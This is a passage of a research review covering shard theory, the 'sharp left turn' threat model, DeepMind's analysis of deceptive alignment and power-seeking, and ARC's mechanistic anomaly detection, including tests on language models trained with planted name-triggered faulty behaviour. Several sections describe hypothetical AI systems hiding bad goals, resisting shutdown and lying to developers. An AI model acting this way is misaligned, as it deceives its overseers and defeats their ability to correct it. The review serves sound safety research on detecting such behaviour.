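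Turner said he was "somewhat confused" about the exact boundary, so he distinguished the two cases by their training history instead. Training that rewarded an agent for diamonds will have taught it to think of plans about diamonds, and training that rewarded it for high grades will have taught it to think of plans about the grader. Shah accepted this but pointed out that the safety of the design then depends on the training history, which the argument had left out. He asked why the mother wouldn't get a son who values *challenging* work, enrols in ever harder courses and gets ever worse grades. Shah seems to have had the stronger argument. Turner drew a real distinction between wanting diamonds and wanting a high diamond rating, but he didn't show that the better motive is any easier to produce.

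### Would an agent guard its own values?

Finally, Turner argues that when an agent can think about its own thinking, its values also steer what it chooses to think about next. If it cares about diamonds, it can predict that imagining a superintelligence designed to fool it would lead to fewer diamonds, so it thinks about better ways of making diamonds instead. It will still make mistakes, but it has no motive to look for them.

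Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, objected that the agent itself decides which ideas count as corrupting. The agent might see an idea as a clever new way to get what it wants, even if its programmers would regard the idea as an exploit. Another commenter pointed out that people, who on Turner's account are made of shards, regularly reason their way into cults and destructive ideologies even though they would rather not be fooled. An AI as capable as a whole society might have to search through as many ideas as a society does, and find as many dangerous ones. Turner granted that dangerous thoughts might be more common than he had supposed, but maintained that an agent trying to avoid them is in far less danger than one looking for them.

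A third objection was that shards may be temporary. One commenter imagined the hard-working boy being sent to a tropical island, where lessons are online and his grandmother keeps baking cakes. Without the cues that used to trigger his good habits, he has to notice that he values hard work, adopt it as an explicit goal and plan for it if he is to keep working. The commenter expected advanced AIs to do the same with all their shards, and to end up with a single explicit goal that might look nothing like the shards it came from. Another reader doubted that this is common even among philosophers, who may profess utilitarianism while making most decisions by habit.

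Soares had raised a similar worry in October, in reply to Turner's plan for building an AI that makes diamonds by rewarding a pretrained model for collecting them. Soares argued that training on diamonds alone produces an unintelligent robot that heads for diamonds. To make it intelligent, developers must also train it on tasks that require thought, and that training will reward other things, such as understanding the world or using memory efficiently. The diamond goal, if it forms at all, will probably come with others, such as a liking for glittering things or for being near diamonds. When the system later reflects on these goals, the result depends on how it settles the conflicts between them. For example, people who enjoy mocking their opponents but feel slightly uneasy about it might embrace the habit or give it up, and the stronger feeling doesn't always determine which they do.

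This is the most damaging reply. Turner argues that an agent will protect its love of diamonds, but this assumes that the love of diamonds already controls its decisions by the time the agent can protect any of its values, and Soares saw no reason to expect that.

Chan had suggested looking for shards in small game-playing networks, and in 2023 Turner and collaborators tried it on a network trained to find cheese in mazes. They identified internal channels that tracked the cheese and could redirect the network by editing them. Turner thought they had found shards. The result is decent evidence for context-dependent goals in a small network, but the experiment doesn't test whether a reflective agent protects its values.

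Work on the theory itself stalled, and Turner later wrote that he had burned out before getting past its introductory material. Some readers had told him that everyone already knew it, and he felt he was failing to get its intuitions across. In a retrospective, he still called his post arguing that reward need not become the system's goal his most important of 2022. But he had become less attached to predicting which shards will form, because he expected the most important AIs to be language models equipped with tools and surrounding software, with no strong goals of their own. Later entries in GreaterWrong's *Shard Theory* list are more about engineering. One from December 2024 describes gradient routing, a way to confine what a network learns from chosen data to a chosen part of it.

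### The sharp left turn

Shard theorists hoped to instill good values early and let the system protect them. However, Soares had already predicted in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022) that an AI will at some point begin to perform well far outside its training conditions, in fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology, and that its alignment will not extend to those fields along with its abilities. He calls this moment the "sharp left turn".

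His main evidence is human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left many descendants, and hunger and sexual desire evolved because they helped achieve this. Once people were clever enough to understand reproductive fitness, they kept enjoying good food and invented condoms rather than adopting fitness as their goal.

Soares expects AI to follow the same pattern because accurate beliefs and effective planning are useful for almost any goal, and many kinds of training therefore favour them. Nothing favours the goals developers intend as strongly. A more capable system also has more reason to resist its limits. Soares imagines a company that trains its AI, across many games, to let certain characters remove it from play. The training appears to work, but after the turn the AI understands that being shut down would stop it from achieving its goals, and it no longer lets those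 characters remove it.

The claim is hard to test in advance. Soares wrote that good answers to moral questions would not count as evidence against it, and conceded that sceptics would probably stay sceptical until it was too late. He called this property of his model inconvenient. It leaves the evolutionary analogy as the main support for the claim.

Pope disputed that analogy in 2023. Evolution could adjust only the genome, while each human brain learned far more in a lifetime, and before there was much culture, nearly all of that learning was lost when the person died. When people became able to pass on what they had learned, their abilities grew rapidly. Training an AI adjusts its learned knowledge directly and keeps the result, so Pope saw no reason to expect a jump from the same cause. Byrnes reviewed the dispute in 2025 and agreed that evolution is a poor model of AI training. But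 he thought part of Soares's worry applied to future systems that keep learning by themselves and develop ideas no human has given them, because those ideas create options that their training never covered.

DeepMind's alignment team had meanwhile broken the scenario into claims that people could dispute separately:

- Capabilities generalise far, into domains that developers did not train for. In stronger versions, they do so in all domains at once, or suddenly.
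- Alignment techniques that used to work fail during this transition.
- Humans can't intervene, because they don't notice in time or can't find a fix in time.

The team suggested that capabilities might grow rapidly if learning moved outside the training process, for example if a model wrote notes to itself and improved faster by reading them than through training. The growth would be sudden if one missing skill had been holding back all the others. For instance, a model that came to understand its own situation could then use everything else it knew to make plans about that situation.

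"Clarifying AI X-risk", which members of the same team posted in November, describes a less dramatic route to disaster that they broadly agreed on. Training gives a model an unintended goal, the model hides it through deceptive alignment, and it then seeks power. In a later review, Victoria Krakovna, one of the DeepMind researchers, called the sharp left turn a special case of this scenario. The broader scenario still requires capabilities to generalise far and humans to fail to intervene, but it doesn't require a sudden or simultaneous jump. Alignment techniques must also miss the deception, but Krakovna expected this usually to happen for reasons other than a leap in capabilities making the techniques fundamentally inadequate.

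### Finding a good goal before the turn

On 25 November the DeepMind team examined what it considered the most promising plan for surviving a sharp left turn. Developers would find a model with beneficial goals beforehand and rely on it to preserve them. If that worked, it would matter less that the developers' own tools failed in the transition. The search would follow four rules:

| What developers detect | What they do |
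|---|---|
| The model understands its situation but has no goals | Restart |
| It has bad goals, or shows early signs of deception | Restart |
| A jump in capabilities is coming and its goals are not yet good | Restart |
| It has good goals but does not yet understand its situation | Train it to understand its situation |

The order matters because a model that understands its situation while it still has bad goals has a reason to hide them.

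Every rule depends on detecting goals, and the team acknowledged that interpretability worked at too low a level for this. The month's best example, the circuit in GPT-2 small, explains how a model picks one of two names, which is still far from detecting a goal. There may also be many more deceptive models than well-meaning ones, in which case the search would usually find a deceptive one. One commenter thought the order was impossible, because a model has to understand what humans and flourishing are before it can aim at human flourishing.

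If the search succeeded, the model would still have to want to keep its goals and be capable of keeping them. It plausibly would want to, since a future version with different goals would do less to achieve its current ones. The team considered whether it could by looking at humans, whose values seem to have survived the arrival of language and writing. But they noted that this may have happened without deliberate effort, because selection kept favouring an interest in relationships and status.

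The model would also have to be able to think about its goals before it gained general abilities. The team thought this likely, because predicting a change in oneself is easier than carrying out ambitious plans. Many people who are bad at planning still know that a trip to Las Vegas might turn them into gamblers. A model that foresaw such a change might refuse to go through the sharp left turn. Still, it could miss gradual changes in its goals, or fail to foresee where a new way of thinking would lead.

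The best reply in the comments was that the plan guards against the wrong failure. A model may keep the same goal throughout and still become dangerous, because the behaviour its developers wanted was never the best way to achieve that goal, and a more capable model can find a better one. Krakovna agreed that this seriously challenged the plan, but expected that a model which truly aimed to be helpful would ask people how to extend its goals to new situations. A second reply conceded that the post had ignored the problem by assuming the model starts with good goals, and that a lot depended on that assumption. *Goal Alignment Is Robust To the Sharp Left Turn* (2022) takes the optimists' side but makes a similar concession. It argues that a safe goal would persist through the turn if developers instilled it early, but warns that training a model to behave well may align its behaviour without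 changing its goal, just as strict parents can get obedience from a child who never adopts their values.

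## Detecting that a model acts for an unusual reason: mechanistic anomaly detection

The DeepMind plan required developers to read a model's goals, which nobody knew how to do. ARC hoped developers would only need a program that could detect when a model had produced a familiar result for an unfamiliar reason. They could then step in without understanding the model themselves.

### The diamond in the vault

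ARC's standard example is a diamond in a vault full of cameras. An AI system is excellent at predicting what the cameras will show over the next hour, and the owners use it to choose a security plan for which it predicts that the cameras will still show the diamond. Some of these plans keep the diamond safe, but others let a thief swap it for a fake or feed false images to the cameras. The prediction is the same in both cases, even if the model internally represents the difference.

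Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting the model to report what it knows rather than what a human observer would believe. Training the model to answer questions about the diamond may not solve this problem, because people would have to grade the answers by looking at the footage, and the model might learn to report what a person would conclude from it.

Christiano described ARC's approach on 25 November, in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022). Developers collect situations in which the diamond appears on camera because it is there. They find an explanation, in terms of the model's weights, for why the model keeps predicting a diamond in those situations. When the model predicts a diamond for a new plan, they check whether the same explanation applies. Suppose the explanation is that a diamond is a stable arrangement of atoms and so reflects the same light from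 one frame to the next. If a robber swaps in a replica between two frames, the picture stays the same because the robber copied the diamond's appearance, so the old explanation no longer applies to the prediction.

Mechanistic anomaly detection looks for inputs that a model handles in an unusual way, while ordinary outlier detection looks for inputs that are themselves unusual. A model may process a strange photograph with its usual mechanisms, or an ordinary-looking request with new ones. Let f(x) be some property of the model's output, such as how strongly it predicts a safe diamond, and let E[f] be the average of f in training. For a new input x\*, the question is how much of f(x\*) − E[f] comes from the mechanisms that made f vary in training.

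This is why Christiano thought the method might catch deceptive alignment. He imagined a video-predicting model that wants to maximise paperclips. In training it decides that it must predict accurately to survive, so its predictions vary only with its beliefs about the videos. After release it gives false answers to help a robot rebellion, so its predictions vary with its strategy. The inputs needn't look odd. If a detector flagged the first lie, developers could shut the model down and retrain it on that case. Christiano noted that this may be inadequate when even a temporary shutdown could cause a catastrophe.

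### Which reasons count as normal

A model may have many reasons for one prediction, and developers won't know which of them are bad. The post's appendix starts with a simple case in which the diamond might appear on camera for N separate reasons, only one of which operates at a time, with probabilities p₁ to pN in training. If developers prepare the training data carefully, they may be confident that the bad reasons together account for at most a small share ε. Any set of reasons that explains at least 1−ε of the behaviour could then be the complete set of good ones. The procedure keeps every such set and flags a new input if any of them fails to explain it.

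Here is how that works with ε = 0.002 and two different training sets:

| Why the diamond appears | Share in set A | Result | Share in set B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No theft | 0.700 | pass | 0.998 | pass |
| Theft stopped | 0.299 | pass | 0.001 | flag |
| Tampering | 0.001 | flag | 0.001 | flag |

In set A, only two combinations reach the required 0.998. The first is all three reasons together, and the second is "no theft" with "theft stopped", which make 0.999. Both explain a stopped theft, but the second leaves out tampering, so the procedure flags only tampering. In set B, "no theft" reaches 0.998 by itself, so the procedure also flags an honest defence.

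When the reasons are separate like these, the procedure flags any reason whose share is ε or less, because the remaining reasons still explain enough without it. In set B, honest defence and tampering are equally rare, so no choice of ε can separate them. Christiano gave an extreme case in which a billion kinds of evidence for a stable diamond are equally common and ε is one in a billion, so the procedure would flag them all. He thought such false alarms were manageable. He was more worried about set B, because a detector that flags a clever new defence as if it were sabotage will hinder anyone who wants an AI to do something new.

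His proposed repair adds a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. Whether nobody attempts a theft or the AI stops one, the diamond is safe, and that single fact makes both the camera and the plate read normally. A tamperer has to fake the two readings separately. The revised procedure therefore looks at why the sensors agree:

1. Keep every partial explanation that accounts for at least 1−ε of the training cases in which both sensors read normally.
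2. For the new input, keep only those that also explain the camera reading and the plate reading taken one at a time.
3. Find the one that explains the least of the agreement between the two. If it leaves the agreement unexplained, flag the input.

When the defence stops a theft, any explanation of the camera's or the plate's reading has to include the fact that the defence kept the diamond safe. The link from a safe diamond to agreeing sensors is already part of the explanation, because the training data can't be explained without it. The agreement is therefore explained, and the procedure doesn't flag the input. When a thief tampers with the sensors, a partial explanation can include that a thief faked the camera and that a thief faked the plate, but omit that it was the same thief. This leaves the agreement unexplained, so the procedure flags the input. Christiano had mostly set this idea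 aside until ARC knew more about how explanations break into parts.

### What ARC meant by an explanation

Mechanistic anomaly detection can't be run until someone defines "explanation" precisely enough for a computer to break an explanation into parts. Christiano thought Redwood's causal scrubbing might supply a definition, but ARC was working on its own definition. The same month, *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) proposed using heuristic arguments, which estimate a quantity from a system's structure by assuming that its parts are independent until someone points out a link between them.

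One of their examples is a small logic circuit with three random input bits, whose output is 1 when exactly one of two intermediate gates is 1. If every gate's inputs are independent, each intermediate gate is 1 with probability 3/8, and the output is 1 with probability (3/8)(5/8) + (5/8)(3/8) = 30/64, or about 47%. The true probability is 25%, because the two gates share an input and usually agree. An argument based on this correlation should lower the estimate. Mathematicians reason in the same way about primes. If they assume independence, they predict infinitely many pairs of consecutive numbers that are both prime, but they revise the prediction when they notice that one number in each pair must be even.

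ARC wanted a middle way between formal proof and interpretability. Formal proof requires certainty, which may be out of reach even for simple properties of small networks. Interpretability requires a person to understand the result, and some networks may not work in a way people can understand. A heuristic argument could be as long and unreadable as the network itself, provided a program could use it. It also consists of separate links, so a detector can remove some and check what the rest still explain, as the procedure above requires.

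The paper mostly sets out a problem for others to solve. Christiano and colleagues listed six properties that a good estimator should have, but they knew of no estimator with all six. One property is that the estimator should respect proofs. Their own best attempt, cumulant propagation, lacks this property because it sometimes gives a negative estimate for the average of a square. For example, suppose X, Y and Z each have mean 0 and variance 1, Y has covariance 0.9 with both X and Z, and nobody has worked out the covariance of X and Z. Cumulant propagation treats the unknown covariance as zero, so it estimates the average of (X − 2Y + Z)² as 6 − 7.2 = −1.2.

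### Objections and Christiano's replies

Vaniver commented on the forum that the important uses of AI would mostly look like set B. A new cancer drug, for example, can't cure a patient for the normal reason, because there are no earlier cures to compare it with. Christiano replied that the patient should *appear* healthy for the normal reason, that they are healthy, but may well *be* healthy for a new reason. He was more confident in the choice of problem than in any particular way of drawing that distinction, because ELK and deceptive alignment are hard enough without novelty. That is a reasonable order for the research, but the method won't be much use for the most valuable tasks until the two-sensor repair, or something like it, works.

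Ramana Kumar suggested that the explanation might still hold after the diamond is stolen. The explanation is about circuits in the model, and what looks like the model's concept of a lasting object may be a stranger concept that happens to match ours in training. A thief could then exploit the difference without making the explanation fail. Christiano didn't think this could happen and asked for a concrete example. He added that an explanation covering both training and the theft would not be a problem, as long as another explanation covered training but not the theft.

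Vikrant Varma suggested that deceptive reasoning might already be part of the usual explanation, for instance because the model had read ARC's post and planned around it. Christiano answered that such a model chooses between telling the truth and turning on its developers, and in training it always chooses to tell the truth. A partial explanation can therefore leave out the choice, assume that the model always tells the truth, and still account for everything in training. When the model lies, this partial explanation fails and the detector flags the lie.

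Kumar also called the approach unfalsifiable. A counterexample would be a model that knows the diamond is unsafe while the usual explanation of its prediction still applies. But Kumar argued that if the model knows that, the usual explanation is already ruled out, so ARC had merely redefined what it means for a model to know something. Christiano replied that people could look for models that intuitively know the difference between two mechanisms when no heuristic argument separates them. He added that once ARC had working methods, people could also test them on real cases of tampering.

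Christiano also had a mathematical version of that search. A quick test for primes checks whether xⁿ leaves the same remainder as x when divided by n. Every prime passes for every x, but so do a few composite numbers, such as 561, by what looks like coincidence. A small change to the test catches these composites. If nobody could efficiently tell them from primes, a number could pass the test through either of two mechanisms that no practical detector could separate. Christiano knew of no case in which two clearly distinct mechanisms couldn't be told apart efficiently, and he asked readers to find one. The idea could fail this way, though the search tests a related conjecture and not the detector itself, which ARC still couldn't write down.

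A longer critique came from David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left sceptical. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025), he imagines a thief who attacks with a swarm of nanobots and an AI that saves the diamond with nanobots of its own. He found it hard to believe that any definition would count this as the usual reason and still exclude tampering. His colleagues agreed that such false alarms would probably occur but thought only outlandish events would cause them, whereas Matolcsi suspected that a slightly different drill would be enough.

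He also doubted that the method would catch a scheming model, which behaves well in training and later betrays its developers, in both cases to gain power. Christiano's answer to Varma works if the explanation includes a separate decision to be honest, which stays constant in training and then flips, but fails if the explanation can't be broken down further than "do whatever gains power". Without a definition of explanation, nobody could say which of these a detector would use. Small acts of sabotage that developers had missed in training would make detection harder, because the decision to be honest wouldn't have been constant even there.

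By then ARC had a newer idea for telling tampering from honest novelty, which relied on half-finished tampering looking incoherent. Deleting half the actions from an honest plan may let a thief take the diamond, but the cameras will agree that it is gone. Deleting half the actions from a tampering plan may leave one camera showing a diamond and another showing an empty vault. Matolcsi thought the idea was clever but pointed to a case it gets wrong, for which ARC had no solution. If a thief tries to tamper with the cameras and the AI defends all of them, deleting half the AI's actions leaves some cameras exposed, so the honest plan looks like tampering.

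Even a much easier version of the problem seemed hopeless to Matolcsi. ARC often assumed that developers already had a slow, trusted model and only needed to detect when a fast, untrusted one would disagree with it. Suppose the slow model plays chess by searching every possible continuation, and the fast one is a neural network. The two often choose the same move, but Matolcsi couldn't imagine how anyone would match the network's activations to parts of the exhaustive search.

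### Tests on "quirky" models

Christiano had encouraged experiments on models known to contain two mechanisms, such as models with a planted backdoor. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tried something similar with two open models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They trained each model to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned "Alice" and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it mentioned "Bob". They used 16 names for each role, because a detector that only spotted the word "Bob" would prove little. The detectors learned what was normal from easy questions with names in the Alice group. They then had to pick out the Bob-group cases among hard questions with names they hadn't seen.

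The researchers scored each detector by the probability that it would rate a random Bob-like case as more anomalous than a random Alice-like one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. Averaged over all the detectors, the scores depended heavily on the model and the subject:

| Subject of the questions | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring numbers | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
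| City populations | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.49 | 0.53 |

The population questions had a very uneven mix of true and false answers, which may have distorted their scores. The mix was not as uneven for the sentiment questions, and both models had learned to treat Alice and Bob differently there, but the average detector still did no better than chance. Across all subjects, the best detector that used no test examples averaged 0.85 on Mistral and 0.76 on Llama. Using unlabelled test examples raised the best averages to 0.94 and 0.79. No detector worked across all models and tasks.

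In one encouraging result, the best Mistral detector still scored 0.93 on questions where Alice and Bob give the same answer. The method is supposed to catch cases like these, where a model reaches a familiar answer in an unfamiliar way. However, the detector may have picked up on the type of name rather than the faulty reasoning. Scores had mostly been higher when the only names were Alice and Bob, which suggests that detectors do use such cues.

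Nobody can build Christiano's procedure, so Johnston and colleagues tested other detectors. Most measured how far a model's activations, or the estimated effects of altering them, lay from those on the trusted examples, and none constructed an explanation. The researchers concluded that such detectors may be good enough when little is at stake. Even so, demand for ways to monitor a model's internals is growing. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved from trying to understand networks completely to work with nearer-term uses, including monitoring activations. One reason is that more of newer models' reasoning is missing from the text they produce.

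### ARC's turn to beating random sampling

ARC still wanted complete explanations, but in 2025 it adopted the more measurable goal of estimating a network's average output better than random sampling can. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) explains why this matters for safety. Suppose a model causes a catastrophe only when three independent conditions hold at once, each with a probability of one in a million. The combined probability is 10⁻¹⁸, so measuring it by random sampling would take about 10¹⁸ trials. Someone who knew about the three conditions could measure each one separately and multiply the results, using about three million trials in all.

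The estimate also has to be "mechanistic", which ARC can't define exactly but illustrates well with an example. Suppose a program has run a network on 100 of its 2ⁿ possible inputs and got 1 every time, but its only argument from the network's structure implies an average output of 0. Sampling would estimate the average as 1, while a mechanistic estimator would give 100/2ⁿ, because it has no argument that the untried inputs behave like the tried ones. This caution is appropriate if the network may be deceptively aligned. ARC conjectures that every network has an explanation, not much longer than the network itself, that lets a mechanistic estimator at least match sampling in the same running time.

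The first results are for untrained networks. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (Hilton, 2026) describes a method that outperforms sampling on wide networks with random weights, without running the network. It uses cumulant propagation, the technique that gave negative values for squares in 2022, to carry averages, variances and more complicated correlations from layer to layer. Hilton compares this result to the base case of a proof by induction and expects the next step, extending it to trained networks, to be much harder.

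Anomaly detection has meanwhile become a lower priority for ARC. In June 2026, ARC researcher Mike Winer described it in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* as an optional part of the plan. Winer thought that it would solve both deceptive alignment and reward hacking (scoring well by cheating) if it worked. But nobody had stated the idea as "a mathematically well-defined conjecture", and ARC had mostly set it aside to work on why models perform well at all. Winer couldn't say how it would work and didn't think anyone else at ARC could either. This makes Kumar's complaint look stronger than it did in 2022, because nobody can test the claim until someone states it precisely.

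Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026. He had been evaluating frontier models for the US government, according to the OpenAI Foundation, whose board he also joined. He thinks there is a 20–30% chance that existing alignment methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, and sees ARC's work as a backup for that case. The work assumes that everything a computation does has a good explanation, and that finding the explanation isn't much harder than training the network. He thinks the first assumption is very likely true and gives the second less than a 50% chance.

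Overall, Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' labour obsolete. He still believes that explanations would help to separate good reasons from bad ones, but he expects finding them to be the main obstacle. In 2022, he had told Vaniver that this was one of the two most likely points of failure. If the new bet is wrong, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.
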